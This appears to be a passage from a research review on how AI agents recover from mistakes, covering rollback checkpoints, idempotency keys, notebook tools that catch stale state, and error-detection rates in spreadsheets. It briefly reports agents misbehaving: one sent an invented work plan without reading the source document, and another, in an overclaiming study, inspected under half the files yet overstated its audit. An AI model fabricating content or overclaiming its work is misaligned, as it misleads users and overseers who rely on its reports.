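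The size of the benefit depends on the tasks. This benchmark contains many operations that an agent can't reverse with ordinary tools, and saved copies help with those. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, agents with AgentRewind completed 83.1%, four tasks more than agents that continued (78.7%). Agents that restarted completed 70.8%.

### Who tells the agent that something is wrong

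The benchmarks behind AgentRewind's 87.8% and CUA-Recovery's 25.5% give agents very different information, so the two figures are weak evidence that saved copies largely solve the problem. Each time an agent submits its work in AgentRewind's benchmark, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one that fails. The agent can then keep trying until five submissions in a row fail at the same requirement. In CUA-Recovery, the agent isn't told whether its earlier work is right.

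AgentRewind's results therefore show how well agents repair a mistake after something else has detected it. That setup is realistic for software with good tests, but less so for a financial workbook, where there may be no list of correct answers. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on outside checks to identify a stalled run.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides for itself when to roll back. A separate call to the agent's model reviews the run whenever the agent asks, and otherwise every four to eight steps, with a shorter wait if the last review raised concerns. The reviewer receives the task, the run so far and warning signs such as repeated actions. If it decides to roll back, another call to the model identifies the part of the run where the problem probably began. To preserve as much good work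 as possible, that call then picks the latest checkpoint in that part from which the agent can avoid the problem.

Yu and colleagues' system is also stricter than AgentRewind about what the agent may remember. Suppose an agent finds a key in a drawer, unlocks a room and then goes back to before it opened the drawer. The agent is still right that the drawer contains a key, but it no longer has the key. AgentRewind leaves it to the agent to make this distinction in its note. Yu and colleagues keep separate lists of facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts and reasons for the latest failure, and leave out any description of the current state.

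The researchers tested three models on household tasks, simulated science experiments and general questions that require tools. Their system had the highest average success with each model, three to seven percentage points above the best alternative. With DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary agent completed 67.9% of the science tasks. Rolling back without keeping lessons gave 69.4%, keeping lessons without rolling back gave 70.5%, and doing both gave 76.8%. Small differences in these tests may be noise, since results for different review schedules varied by several points with no clear pattern.

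Rolling back more often doesn't necessarily help. In the same experiment, an earlier rollback system rolled back about three times per task and completed 53.5% of tasks, fewer than the ordinary agent. The new system rolled back less than once per task.

Yu and colleagues did not test their system against AgentRewind. Its smaller gains may reflect the lack of outside feedback, but the tasks, models and step limits also differ.

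### What a rollback can't undo

AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace, and it skips some of those, such as Git's internal version-control records and files that hold passwords. It doesn't restore data held by outside services or running programs, so restoring a notebook's variables would require a checkpoint of the kernel.

A rollback can't reverse messages or payments either. Two of the failed runs in CUA-Recovery contain such actions. In one, GPT 5.5 had to summarise a project document and email the summary to a colleague. It sent an invented work plan and deadline without ever opening the document. In the other, EvoCUA-32B had to order trophies for an awards ceremony. The list had ten categories, but the agent counted nine and ordered nine trophies.

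Suppose EvoCUA-32B had noticed its miscount and rolled back to the moment before it read the list. The shop would still have had the order for nine, but the agent's context would no longer have contained any record of it. If the agent then counted correctly and ordered ten, the office would receive 19 trophies. The agent could avoid this only if its note mentioned the first order or if it checked the shop's order history.

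Rollback can create a new mistake when the agent's actions have had effects outside the environment being restored. The agent's restored context was accurate when the harness saved it but is now out of date. A log of every outside action, stored where a rollback can't remove it, would at least let the harness give the restored agent a record of what has already happened.

When AgentRewind restores an earlier state, it reads the earlier actions from its log without performing them again. A system that resets the environment and replays every action up to the chosen point would send each email and place each order a second time. Replaying actions is harmless on a simulated computer, where researchers use it to rebuild states, but not on a live one.

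### Compensation and idempotency keys

When an agent can't undo an action, it may be able to offset it with a new one. Engineers call this *compensation*. An agent that ordered nine trophies when ten were needed should order one more. A wrong payment may call for a refund, and a wrong email for a correction.

Unlike rollback, compensation leaves both the original action and the compensating one on record. It may also be incomplete, since a refund may not return the transaction fee, and a correction doesn't help if a colleague has already acted on the wrong deadline. The compensating action can itself fail, for example if the shop has sold out. The agent also needs to know exactly what it did the first time. If it needed ten trophies and ordered nine, it has to know about those nine to order one more rather than another ten.

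Duplicate actions have a different remedy. An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to 110 is idempotent, but raising it by 10% is not. Many payment services let a program make a request safe to repeat by attaching an *idempotency key*, a unique label for that request. The service stores the label with the result. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored result instead of charging the customer again. This solves the problem Wang and colleagues describe, in which a service carries out a request but its reply gets lost.

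The protection depends on the second request carrying the same key. An ordinary program retries by sending an exact copy of the original request, but an agent that has gone back to a checkpoint writes the request again. If the harness creates a random key for each new request, the service treats the second request as new and carries out the order again. A key computed from the content of the request also fails if the agent changes a single word of the delivery note. Storing the key doesn't help if the harness keeps it in the part of the state that the rollback erases.

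A more robust key would identify the purpose of the action, such as "trophies for this year's ceremony", and the harness would store the key where a rollback can't change it. The second order would then have the same key as the first, even if the agent worded the order differently.

But this would not give the office ten trophies. Some services would return the old confirmation for nine, and others would return an error because the quantity had changed. The key prevents a duplicate order, but the agent still has to compensate for the original mistake by ordering one more. Services typically keep keys for a limited time, so a key may not prevent a duplicate if the agent resends the order days later.

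The safest option is often to delay the outside action. If the harness queues orders and emails and sends them only after the agent has finished and checked its work, a rollback can still remove them from the queue. This doesn't work when later steps depend on the reply, for example when the agent must know whether a supplier accepts an order before it can plan the delivery.

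## Tests of environments that flag or rule out stale state

Rolling back files and context helps only after something has revealed a mistake. Notebook software can help reveal mistakes caused by stale or hidden state, because it can track which cells have run and what they changed. Some tools warn about stale state, some block code that would cause it, and others restore the right starting state before each cell runs.

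### Restarting and running every cell

The simplest check is to restart the notebook's kernel and run every cell from the top, which needs no special tool. Each displayed output then comes from the current code in its current order, and memory holds nothing left over from deleted cells or earlier edits. Rerunning the notebook doesn't show that the code is right, and it doesn't undo changes to files or databases.

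A restart also fixes a mismatch without reporting it. In the price example, the total changes from 1,210 to 1,100 and the old figure disappears. Anyone who has already sent out the bill won't learn that the total changed unless they saved the earlier outputs and compare them with the new ones.

The time needed to rerun a whole notebook varies widely. Freund and colleagues ran 61 popular notebooks from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, after excluding those that took an hour or more. A full run took a median of 98 seconds and ranged from under two seconds to 52 minutes. An agent that made 50 edits to the median notebook and reran everything after each would wait about 82 minutes in total.

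Some notebooks are unsafe to run twice. *Plainbook* gives the example of a cell that adds a biology student to a database. Every full run adds another student, so checking the notebook by rerunning it creates an error.

A common shortcut after editing a notebook is to run only the edited cell and everything below it. *When Do Reactive Notebooks Fail to React?* compared this with running every cell in a fresh kernel, using Rex, a set of tests from Brown University that includes 38 realistic edits to 12 machine-learning notebooks. The full run gave the correct result for all 38 edits, but ran 3.3 times as many cells as necessary. The researchers' full run also deleted any files the notebook had created, which Jupyter's restart command doesn't do. The shortcut ran 2.3 times as many cells as necessary, but gave the wrong result for four of the 33 edits that didn't involve files or random numbers.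 It can go wrong when a cell overwrites its own input. For example, if cell 2 raises a price, rerunning it raises the price again.

### FlowBook: blocking cells that are unsafe to rerun

Freund and colleagues built FlowBook, a Jupyter extension, to guarantee output consistency without constantly rerunning the whole notebook. Output consistency means that the displayed outputs match those from a clean run of the current code. If cells draw random numbers, the outputs need only match one possible run.

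FlowBook enforces a stricter condition called *rerun consistency*, which has four rules:

- A cell must not overwrite a value that it reads.
- A cell may read only values that a cell above it has written.
- A cell must not read a value that a cell below it writes.
- A cell must not overwrite a value that a cell above it reads.

Cell 2 of the price example, `price = price * 1.1`, breaks the first rule. FlowBook blocks it the first time it runs, so the price stays at 100. The `new_price` version of cell 2 passes, as long as cell 3 uses the new variable.

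To apply the rules, FlowBook copies the notebook's variables before a cell runs and records what the cell reads. Afterwards it compares the variables with the copy, which also reveals changes made inside software libraries. If the cell has broken a rule, FlowBook restores the copy and explains the problem. Otherwise it marks as stale every other cell whose output may no longer be valid. When no stale cells remain, the notebook is output consistent. Freund and colleagues proved this and checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. The guarantee depends on FlowBook recording every relevant read and write.

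FlowBook flagged 203 of the 999 cells in the 61 Kaggle notebooks, and 48 of the notebooks (79%) had at least one flagged cell. (The 74% that the *CRANE-LLM* paper cites presumably comes from an earlier version of the study.) The notebooks had just run from top to bottom, so their outputs were still consistent. Freund and colleagues then reran the flagged cells, or earlier cells whose inputs the flagged cells had overwritten, to see what would change.

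| Effect of rerunning | Flagged cells | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A visible output or a written file changed | 126 | 62% |
| Only values in memory changed | 43 | 21% |
| The cell wrote the same values again | 23 | 11% |
| None (false alarm) | 11 | 5% |

About one warning in six therefore concerned a cell that was harmless to rerun. The share of cells that go wrong in practice depends on how often people or agents rerun them, so the 62% doesn't measure it. An agent that debugs by rerunning cells would probably run into these problems more often than someone who works straight through.

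Freund and colleagues also asked an agent, Claude Code, to fix the violations, and gave it the rules and some examples. It repaired all 203 cells. A second agent reviewed the changes, and a program compared the outputs with the originals. These checks rejected the first repairs in seven notebooks, and Claude Code then corrected them. Each attempt took a median of 14 seconds, plus the time to rerun cells. Agents in the recovery experiments often noticed a mistake and still failed to repair it, but in this test the agent received FlowBook's report of which cell was at fault and which rule it had broken.

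The checks added a median of 26 milliseconds per cell, and less than half a second for 98% of cells. The added time depends mainly on how much data FlowBook has to copy, not on how long the cell runs. Of the 48 reruns in which the checks took more than a second, 25 came from one notebook with a 4.3-gigabyte table of numbers. Peak memory use rose by a median of 4.8%.

FlowBook also requires users to change how they write code. For example, they have to write a whole new column instead of correcting one entry in a table that an earlier cell created. They can exempt cells that only inspect data, but its guarantees then don't cover those cells. FlowBook checks a cell only after running it, so although it can restore variables and files, it can't recall an email the cell has sent.

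All these results come from FlowBook's makers, who tested it on one kind of notebook and haven't yet run a user study.

### Reactive notebooks

A *reactive* notebook works more like a spreadsheet. marimo, a reactive notebook for Python, reads each cell's code to find which variables it defines and uses, and builds a dependency graph. When someone edits and runs a cell, marimo also runs the cells that depend on it, or marks them as stale if the user prefers. The graph determines the order in which cells run, regardless of their positions on the page. According to marimo's documentation, deleting a cell also deletes its variables from memory, so later code can't keep using them unnoticed.

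marimo doesn't let two cells define the same variable. It would reject the price example before running it, because cells 1 and 2 both define `price`.

Building the graph from the code alone adds no delay while cells run. But marimo's developers acknowledge that the graph misses *mutations*, changes made inside an existing object. Suppose one cell creates a list of orders, a second adds an order to it and a third counts them. Running the second cell again adds the order a second time, but marimo doesn't rerun the count.

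Rex tests this weakness independently. Besides the 12 real notebooks, it contains 87 small artificial ones, each with one edit. The table compares marimo with IPyflow, a reactive Jupyter extension designed to track mutations as cells run.

| What the edit involves | Tests | marimo | IPyflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a variable a new value | 18 | All correct | All correct |
| Redefining a variable from another cell | 14 | Refused to run | 13 correct |
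| Changing an existing object | 45 | Not supported, no warning | 34 correct |
| Files, random numbers or other outside state | 10 | Not supported, no warning | 1 correct, no warning |

Refusing to run is a safe response, because the user knows that something has to change. The unsupported mutations are more dangerous because the notebook doesn't warn the user that its guarantee no longer applies. Rex includes many mutations by design, so the table doesn't measure how often marimo fails in ordinary use. But changes to existing objects were also among the most common problems that FlowBook found in the Kaggle notebooks.

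IPyflow caught more mutations, but in the real notebooks it ran 2.8 times as many cells as needed. After one small edit to a notebook that trained three independent models, it spent 25 minutes rerunning parts that the edit hadn't affected. Its developers fixed some of the faults after the researchers reported them, so the current version may do better.

Automatic reruns are risky when cells affect the outside world. If a cell that orders trophies depends on a cell that counts award categories, correcting the count could trigger a second order. In such notebooks, marking dependent cells as stale is safer than rerunning them automatically.

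### Agents inside a live marimo session

marimo's developers have also built a tool, marimo pair, that lets coding agents work in a running notebook. Manz, Scolnick and Agrawal, in *Beyond the Shell*, explain why they abandoned their first design, in which the agent inspected the notebook through a fixed set of read-only tools and changed it by editing its file. The tools couldn't answer questions that the developers hadn't foreseen. Errors from an edit also stayed in the notebook, so the agent couldn't tell whether its change had worked.

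In the current design, the agent runs Python code directly in the kernel. It can read every variable, and any new variables it creates while exploring disappear when the code finishes. To change the notebook itself, it submits a batch of edits. marimo checks the batch for invalid syntax, variables defined twice and circular dependencies, and rejects the whole batch if any check fails. marimo's developers say the agent can work alone or alongside a person.

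This could prevent several of the mistakes that agents make in ordinary notebooks. For instance, a half-finished batch can't leave the notebook partly edited. But Manz and colleagues overstate the protection when they say that marimo guarantees no hidden state between cells, since Rex shows that marimo can miss mutations. The exploratory code may even add a new way for mutations to be missed. If an agent adds an order to an existing list while exploring, the order would presumably remain after the temporary variables are gone, and no cell would show where it came from.

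Manz and colleagues report no success rates for agents with and without the tool, and leave a proper evaluation to future work. They expect the tool to help most in tasks that have many possible approaches and take a lot of time or computation to restart.

### Plainbook: always starting from the same state

Plainbook avoids hidden state by fixing the order of execution. The first cell starts from an empty state, and each later cell always runs in the state left by the cell above it. The kernel saves a checkpoint of each state so that it doesn't have to rerun the earlier cells every time.

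In the price example, cell 2 always starts from the checkpoint in which the price is 100, so the price afterwards is 110 no matter how many times the cell runs. Unlike FlowBook and marimo, Plainbook doesn't require the author to rewrite the cell.

Plainbook is for people who don't read code. They describe each step in ordinary language, and an AI model writes the code. When a user edits a cell's description, Plainbook treats the code in every later cell as invalid, because the variables it uses may have changed meaning. If the user then runs the last cell, Plainbook regenerates and runs every cell from the edited one onwards. Its makers call this slow and overly cautious, since most of the later code is usually still valid.

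The checkpoints hold only Python variables, not open files or databases, so running the biology cell twice still adds two students. The makers suggest that database transactions and logs could eventually solve this. They tried Plainbook on data analysis for a university committee and found it quick and easy to use, but report no measurements or comparison with another notebook.

### A large test of notebook checkpoints

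Fang, Chockchowwat and colleagues (2025) did make such a comparison in *Large-scale Evaluation of Notebook Checkpointing with AI Agents*. They tested their own tool, Kishuboard, which saves a notebook's code and variables and can restore any earlier version.

GPT-4o wrote code to predict which Titanic passengers survived. The researchers repeatedly picked a random earlier cell and had the model continue differently from there, creating a new branch of the analysis. They generated ten sessions of 100 branches each and ran the same code under three strategies: restarting the kernel for every branch, continuing in the same kernel, and restoring the right checkpoint with Kishuboard.

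Continuing was the fastest strategy, but it caused 355 *branch interferences*, in which one branch used a variable that another had changed. In one case, a branch replaced the test data with a new sample that overlapped with the training data. A later branch measured its model's accuracy on that sample and got a misleading result without any error message.

Restarting and restoring checkpoints both avoided interference. On average, Kishuboard took 23% less time than restarting for heavier computations and 15% less for lighter ones. It was slightly slower in one of the ten sessions, where rerunning the shared cells took less time than loading a checkpoint. On a larger dataset of 450 megabytes, three branches took 271 seconds with restarts, 169 with Kishuboard and 141 in a single kernel. The checkpoints took up 358 megabytes. Kishuboard occasionally crashed on the larger datasets.

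An agent with access to its own history would probably cause fewer than the 355 interferences found in this test. When the model wrote a new branch, the researchers cut its conversation back to the branching point, so it had no record of the other branches. An agent working in one kernel would normally have them in its log, and Mao and colleagues expect it to take them into account. It might then copy the data or choose new variable names, as Fang and colleagues say experienced people do. The test therefore shows what happens when code written for a clean state runs in a used one. An agent whose harness has shortened its history is in a similar situation.

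More frequent checkpoints don't always save more time. *RippleCP* (2026) found that a coding agent's first checkpoint saved 100 seconds per task. A second checkpoint one step later protected 41.8 seconds of work but made the task 1.1 seconds slower.

### Predicting crashes before a cell runs

Before a cell runs, CRANE-LLM, by Wang and colleagues, tries to predict whether it will crash, so that the cell can't leave the kernel half updated. FlowBook, by contrast, finds a problem after a cell has run, and a checkpoint helps only if someone goes back to it. CRANE-LLM gives a language model the code of the cells that have already run, the code of the next cell, and a summary of the variables the next cell will use. The model also explains its prediction.

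The summary matters because the code often doesn't show what the data look like. In one notebook, a cell applied a trained model to new data from a file. The kernel showed that the model expected 58 columns but the data had only 53. GPT-5 found the problem when it was given that information, but predicted no crash when it wasn't.

Wang and colleagues tested three models on JunoBench, their own collection of 111 Kaggle notebooks that crash, each paired with a corrected version. Under "Prediction and cause", a predicted crash counts as correct only if the model's explanation was also right.

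| Model | Prediction only, code alone | Prediction only, code and kernel data | Prediction and cause, code alone | Prediction and cause, code and kernel data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.1% | 80.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 69.8% | 77.9% | 63.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.6% | 73.4% | 58.1% | 65.3% |

Kernel data improved every score, but for prediction alone, only Qwen's gain was statistically significant. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may predict more accurately.

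The accuracy figures would be different in ordinary work, because half of the test notebooks crash. With kernel data, GPT-5 caught 88 of the 111 crashes and falsely flagged 20 of the 111 corrected notebooks, or 18%. If only 5% of an agent's cells would crash, the same rates would produce about 40 correct warnings and 171 false ones per 1,000 cells, so about four out of five warnings would be wrong. The share of false warnings may be lower in practice, since a corrected version of a faulty cell is probably harder to judge than a typical working cell.

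GPT-5 takes 1.6 seconds on average to predict whether a cell will crash. Wang and colleagues estimate that not having to rerun earlier cells after a crash would save 1,103 seconds over the 111 crashing notebooks, or about ten seconds each. This estimate counts only the predictions made just before a crash, and it includes crashes that GPT-5 missed. If one cell in 20 crashes, checking all 20 takes 32 seconds, which is longer than the ten seconds saved. The saving could be larger in practice, because the estimate leaves out the time to restart the kernel and the benchmark uses reduced datasets. In one notebook, the crash came after 82 seconds of training. It seems sensible to run the check before slow cells and skip it for fast ones.

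CRANE-LLM looks only for crashes. A cell that runs smoothly and raises the price twice is outside its scope.

### Wrong results in a consistent notebook

*When Do Reactive Notebooks Fail to React?* treats spreadsheets as the standard notebooks should meet, because spreadsheet users can rely on every change to update all dependent cells. But field audits found errors in most spreadsheets, mainly typed-in numbers, wrong references and faulty logic. Recalculation corrects none of these errors and passes their effects on to every dependent cell.

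The comparison suggests that running a notebook's cells in perfect order would not fix wrong logic, wrong inputs or omissions. Recalculation may still prevent other errors, but audits can't count the errors it prevented, and nobody has audited a matching set of spreadsheets without recalculation.

Whether FlowBook and marimo catch a mistake on the what-if question in the Netflix analysis depends on how the agent changes the cutoff for film length. If it overwrites the cutoff in a new cell, FlowBook blocks the cell because earlier cells read that value, and marimo rejects the second definition. If it instead edits the cell that defines the cutoff and forgets to change it back, both miss the mistake because every result will be consistent with a cutoff that the user wanted to try only once. A reactive notebook would then spread the wrong value faster than an ordinary one.

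These tools also can't detect misread instructions or poor professional judgement, which were the main causes of the spreadsheet agents' faulty workbooks. None of the evaluations of notebook tools measured whether agents get more answers right when they work in an environment that flags or rules out stale state.

Plainbook's makers added separate checks for faulty logic. A user can ask a different AI model to compare a cell's code with its description, or run the cell on a few rows of data whose answer is easy to work out by hand. A user can also test values at different points in the notebook against each other, for example to confirm that a filter hasn't dropped any football matches from the data. The makers found the tests on small data essential for complicated steps, but they didn't count how many errors any of the checks caught or missed.

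## Inspection experiments: how many errors people, software and models find

To measure what share of errors a check catches, researchers have to know how many errors there are. In the usual experiment, they add a known number of errors, called *seeded errors*, to a correct spreadsheet. Inspectors then search the sheet, and their *detection rate* is the share of seeded errors they find.

A few experiments use *natural errors*, which people or agents made themselves. Someone then has to count the errors by comparing each spreadsheet with a known solution. This takes more work but avoids guessing what real mistakes look like.

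### Inspection, testing and auditing

Aurigemma and Panko distinguish inspection, testing and auditing, which spreadsheet users often treat as the same thing. An inspector reads every formula and tries to find every error. A tester enters sets of inputs and compares the results with the right answers. An auditor, in the strict sense, checks only a sample, to judge how well an organisation controls its spreadsheets. Most published spreadsheet "audits" were inspections by this definition.

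Testing is the standard method for software, but it needs an *oracle*, a way to know the right result. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, considers this the main obstacle for spreadsheets, because often the only way to calculate the right answer is to build a second spreadsheet. Testing is easier after a small edit. The tester enters the old inputs again and checks that the edit changed only the results it should have. This catches errors introduced by the edit, but not errors the sheet already had. For example, the London Whale model would have passed such a test every time, even though it divided by a sum instead of an average.

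Many people check a spreadsheet by looking it over to see whether the numbers seem reasonable. Panko found no evidence that this catches the most serious errors, though its defenders often assume it does.

### One inspector

Panko's average detection rate of 60% comes from nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) planted 42 errors in a three-sheet workbook and had 13 professionals and 34 accounting and finance students correct them directly. A small program recorded which cells each person selected and for how long.

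The professionals corrected 72% of the errors and the students 58%. An earlier experiment found no benefit from spreadsheet experience, but it relied on participants' own descriptions of that experience. The newer experiment included only 13 professionals, so it doesn't settle whether experience helps.

People who looked at more cells also corrected more errors. The number of cells a person selected for more than 0.3 seconds accounted for about 64% of the variation in errors corrected. Some of this correlation may exist because careful people both look at more cells and think harder about each one.

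But participants sometimes looked at a faulty cell without correcting it. One formula gave a warning when expenses passed 7,000, although a note on the sheet set the limit at 70,000. Nearly all the professionals checked this formula twice, but only 38% corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals overlooked the wrong number because they understood the formula's logic at once.

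Finding an error did not guarantee a correct repair either. Another formula took a figure from the wrong cell on a different sheet and multiplied it by four to get a yearly total. The right cell already held a yearly total, so the repair had to change the reference and remove the multiplication. Eleven of the 13 professionals noticed that something was wrong, but only five repaired the formula properly. Four of the other six corrected the reference but left the multiplication in place. The computer-use agents in the recovery experiments had the same difficulty.

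The share of errors found also depends on what inspectors think they are looking for. Students in Bishop and McDaid's experiment corrected 11% of spelling mistakes and similar clerical errors. In an earlier experiment with nearly the same workbook, the instructions mentioned that there might be spelling mistakes, and students found 66% of them.

### Groups, and how fast they should work

In Panko's 1999 experiment, participants first searched for errors alone, then met in teams of three to combine their lists and look for more. Individuals found 63% of the errors, and teams found 83%.

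Bishop and McDaid's participants worked separately, but the researchers calculated the share of errors that groups of three students would have corrected by pooling their work. Averaged over every possible group, the share was 81%, up from 58% for a single student. All of this gain came from students finding different errors. According to Bishop and McDaid, the gain in Panko's teams also came only from pooling, so discussion added nothing.

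Three people who search separately and merge their lists may therefore do about as well as a team that meets. The 81% assumes that merging loses no correct findings. It is well below the 93% that three people would reach if each independently found 58% of the errors, because the students tended to miss the same errors.

Panko recommends that spreadsheet inspectors adopt the rules Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s for inspecting program code. A team usually has three or four members, including a moderator who runs the process. The inspectors first attend a meeting that introduces the code, then study it alone, and finally meet to look for errors. Individual study and the final meeting should each take no more than two hours, at about 100 to 200 lines an hour, so one inspection can cover 200 to 400 lines.

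Panko supports these limits with industry data, including a 1993 study by Weller. The table shows how many errors Weller's teams found per 100 lines of code.

| Team size | Under 200 lines an hour | 200 lines an hour or more |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Four | 3.1 | 2.5 |

Slower teams and larger teams found more errors, but nobody knew how many the code contained, so these counts aren't detection rates. Finding more errors could also have slowed teams down, since they had to stop and record each one. The evidence for combining several people's findings is stronger than the evidence for any particular speed.

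Aurigemma and Panko suspect that the audit of 50 working spreadsheets missed many errors because it was too quick, but the auditors' lack of contact with the developers is a better reason to suspect that they missed errors. In a spreadsheet of median size, the auditors covered only about 30 to 60 unique formulas an hour. That is well within Fagan's limit, although they may have exceeded it in the largest workbooks.

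### People and checking programs find different errors

Checking programs flag suspicious cells in a spreadsheet, such as one whose formula differs from its neighbours', for a person to examine. Aurigemma and Panko reproduce the results of a 2004 thesis in which Warren Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet. He tested 11 checking programs and 65 people, who had used spreadsheets for almost seven years on average. Programs that came close to identifying an error received partial credit. Some of the errors appear below.

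| Seeded error | Found by people | Found by programs |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Date handling that fails after 1999 | 2% | 36% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| 25 typed in place of the cell C25 | 55% | 36% |
| Typing mistake in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Variable left out of a formula | 58% | 18% |
| Operations in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |
| Average of all 15 errors | 37% | 27% |

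A number stored as text looks normal on the screen, but Excel leaves it out of a sum. A program can read how the cell is stored, so most of the programs found this error and few people did. A formula with a missing variable is still valid, and nothing in the cell shows that it is incomplete, but a person can notice the omission by thinking about what the formula should calculate.

Because programs and people find different errors, a program can help more than its average detection rate suggests. Suppose that a person and a program find each error in Anderson's full list independently, at the rates he measured. One person would find 37% of the errors, a person and a typical program together 54%, and two people 55%. The program adds almost as much as a second person and takes far less time.

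Anderson's participants did much worse than the usual 60%, so that average depends heavily on which errors the researcher plants. *Thinking is Bad* gives rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips such as mistyped numbers, 40% to 60% for faulty formulas, and nearly zero for mistakes in the overall model, including omissions. Compared with those rates, the slips in Anderson's sheet were much harder to find and his omitted variable was much easier, perhaps because it was missing from a single formula. An inspector may have no formula to question if the developer forgot an entire type of cost.

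### Errors that nobody planted

In some tests, checking programs appeared to do about as well as a human inspector. In 2001, Nixon and O'Hara tested several products on a version of a company's spreadsheet with 17 planted errors. The best two found 84% and 80% of them, counting near misses. Nixon had planted the errors and judged most of the results himself, so he knew what each program was supposed to find.

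Aurigemma and Panko used natural errors instead. Business students had built spreadsheets that forecast two years of income for a maker of slow cookers. The 44 spreadsheets in the comparison contained 97 errors, with each counted only where it began. Other students each inspected one spreadsheet, without knowing whether it contained any errors, and found 54 of the 97, or 56%.

For the comparison with software, five more experienced students ran two programs, Excel's built-in error checker and Spreadsheet Professional. They knew where every error was and only had to decide whether a program had flagged it in a way that would help an inspector. They were instructed to give the programs the benefit of the doubt. Only five of the 970 judgements (97 errors × two programs × five students) were positive.

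Aurigemma and Panko conclude that the programs caught 0.5% of the errors, which is a little harsh. All five judgements that a program had flagged an error came from the same student, though the students were presumably looking at much the same flags. The programs flagged five of the 97 errors, or about 5%, if that student was right, and none if the other four were. People found a far larger share in either case.

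The reason seems to be the kind of error. *Planning errors*, in which the developer had the wrong idea before typing anything, made up 84% of the total. A student who misunderstands how to calculate an expense may enter the same wrong formula for both years, leaving no break in the pattern for a program to detect. People also detected a smaller share of planning errors (48%) than of *execution errors* (69%), in which the plan was right but the entry was wrong.

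Researchers who plant errors tend to choose ones that are easy to define, such as a range that stops one row short. Checking software looks for the same kinds of pattern, so tests with planted errors can make it look better than it is. Aurigemma and Panko point out that the earlier tests included few errors of domain knowledge or missing pieces of logic.

The audit of 50 working spreadsheets seems to contradict this result, but it counted errors differently. The auditors found 37% of the errors with checking programs, 43% with maps of the formulas' structure, and only 18% by reading the remaining formulas. They read the formulas last, so errors that a reader would also have found were already counted under the programs and maps. Many of the errors were also harmless typed-in numbers, which a program can easily flag. The student experiment counted only errors that made a number wrong, and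 it didn't test maps. Checking programs therefore seem useful for a first pass, but the absence of flags is very weak evidence that the calculation is right.

### Language models as inspectors

A language model can read a formula, its labels and the original request together, so it might find errors that pattern-based software misses. Thorne (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* as part of the FLARE benchmark. One task was to find 12 errors seeded in a small profit-and-loss sheet for a computer chip factory. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, while the other 19 models found between 2 and 11. The average was 67%, close to the usual rate for people, though that rate comes from a different spreadsheet.

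The more advanced models were good at finding wrong formulas but more likely to miss surface errors, such as a price of 50 instead of 500. They did badly on another task, a set of formulas for classifying triangles by side length, which contained four seeded logic errors. No model pointed out more than one. Newer models have surpassed these results, and the chip factory sheet can't be used to measure further improvement in the best models because one has already found every error in it.

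*SpreadsheetBench 2* includes a much harder test of 100 debugging tasks. Finance professionals built correct workbooks, averaging 21 sheets, and planted errors of ten types in them. The model has to find and repair the errors without being told what or where they are. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, got about half of the affected cells right but fully repaired only 12% of the workbooks. A workbook counts as fully repaired only if every cell matches the expert's version, including cells the model should have left alone.

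Neither figure is a detection rate. A task requires changes to 657 cells on average, mostly because one mistake can affect many cells, so correcting a single reference may fix hundreds of them. A model can also find an error and repair it badly, as the professionals did with the yearly total.

The hardest category was formulas that display an error value such as `#REF!`, where the best model, GPT-5.2, got only 22% of the affected cells right. These errors are the easiest to notice, so the low score probably reflects the difficulty of repairing them. `#REF!` means that a cell reference in the formula is no longer valid, and the model has to work out from the rest of the workbook which cell the formula used.

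Claude Opus 4.6 failed most often because it inspected too little of the workbook or chose the wrong cells to change. When the error was a wrong sign, Claude got 87% of the affected cells right and GPT-5.2 got 20%, but GPT-5.2 did better on double counting. Combining the two models' findings might help, as it does for people, but the study didn't test this.

The debugging scores on Ma, Zhang and colleagues' *SpreadsheetBench* leaderboard date from March 2026, and models have improved since. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested newer models on 70 professional questions about complete workbooks and data files. Gemini 4 Argon met every requirement in 38.3% of its attempts, 28 percentage points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro had fully repaired 7% of the debugging workbooks in *SpreadsheetBench 2*.

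*GDP.xlsx* requires similar thoroughness, although it doesn't ask models to find errors. In 39 of its tasks, the answer must include every item in a set and nothing else. In one failed attempt, a model listing upcoming rent changes left out three tenancies that qualified only through a clause recorded on another sheet. The improvement suggests that the debugging scores are out of date, but it doesn't show by how much.

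### False alarms and unread files

A detection rate can make an inspector look better than it is, because an inspector who flags every cell finds every error. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (Xue, 2026), two models checked records of agents' actions that contained zero, one or two planted defects. The model that most often found both defects also reported problems in 98 of 100 clean records. Only about 15% of its findings were correct, and it named the two defects and nothing else in 21 of 100 cases.

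Seeding can also leave the answer key incomplete. In some records in the first version of Xue's test, the planted change broke two rules, but the key listed only one. A model that correctly reported the other violation therefore lost points for a false alarm. In the new version, a program checks that each record breaks exactly the rules in its answer key.

Coverage matters for agents as well as for people. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes security audits of 100 files with four planted defects. In runs the paper chose as illustrations, GPT-5.6-luna opened every file and found all four defects, GPT-5.6-terra opened 75 and found two, and Claude Fable 5 opened 41, found none, and overclaimed in its report. These runs don't show how often each model behaves this way, but they do show why an agent's report of finding no errors means little without a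 record of which files it opened.

### Do planted errors flatter models too?

*MBABench* comes closest to a direct comparison, because it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader of workbooks on both planted and natural errors. The model missed four of more than 50 planted errors, including both formulas that would break when copied. On workbooks that agents had built, it agreed with experts on 92% of 408 judgements. This figure includes correct work that the model recognised as correct, so it isn't a detection rate, but it gives no sign that the model's performance collapsed as the checking programs' did.

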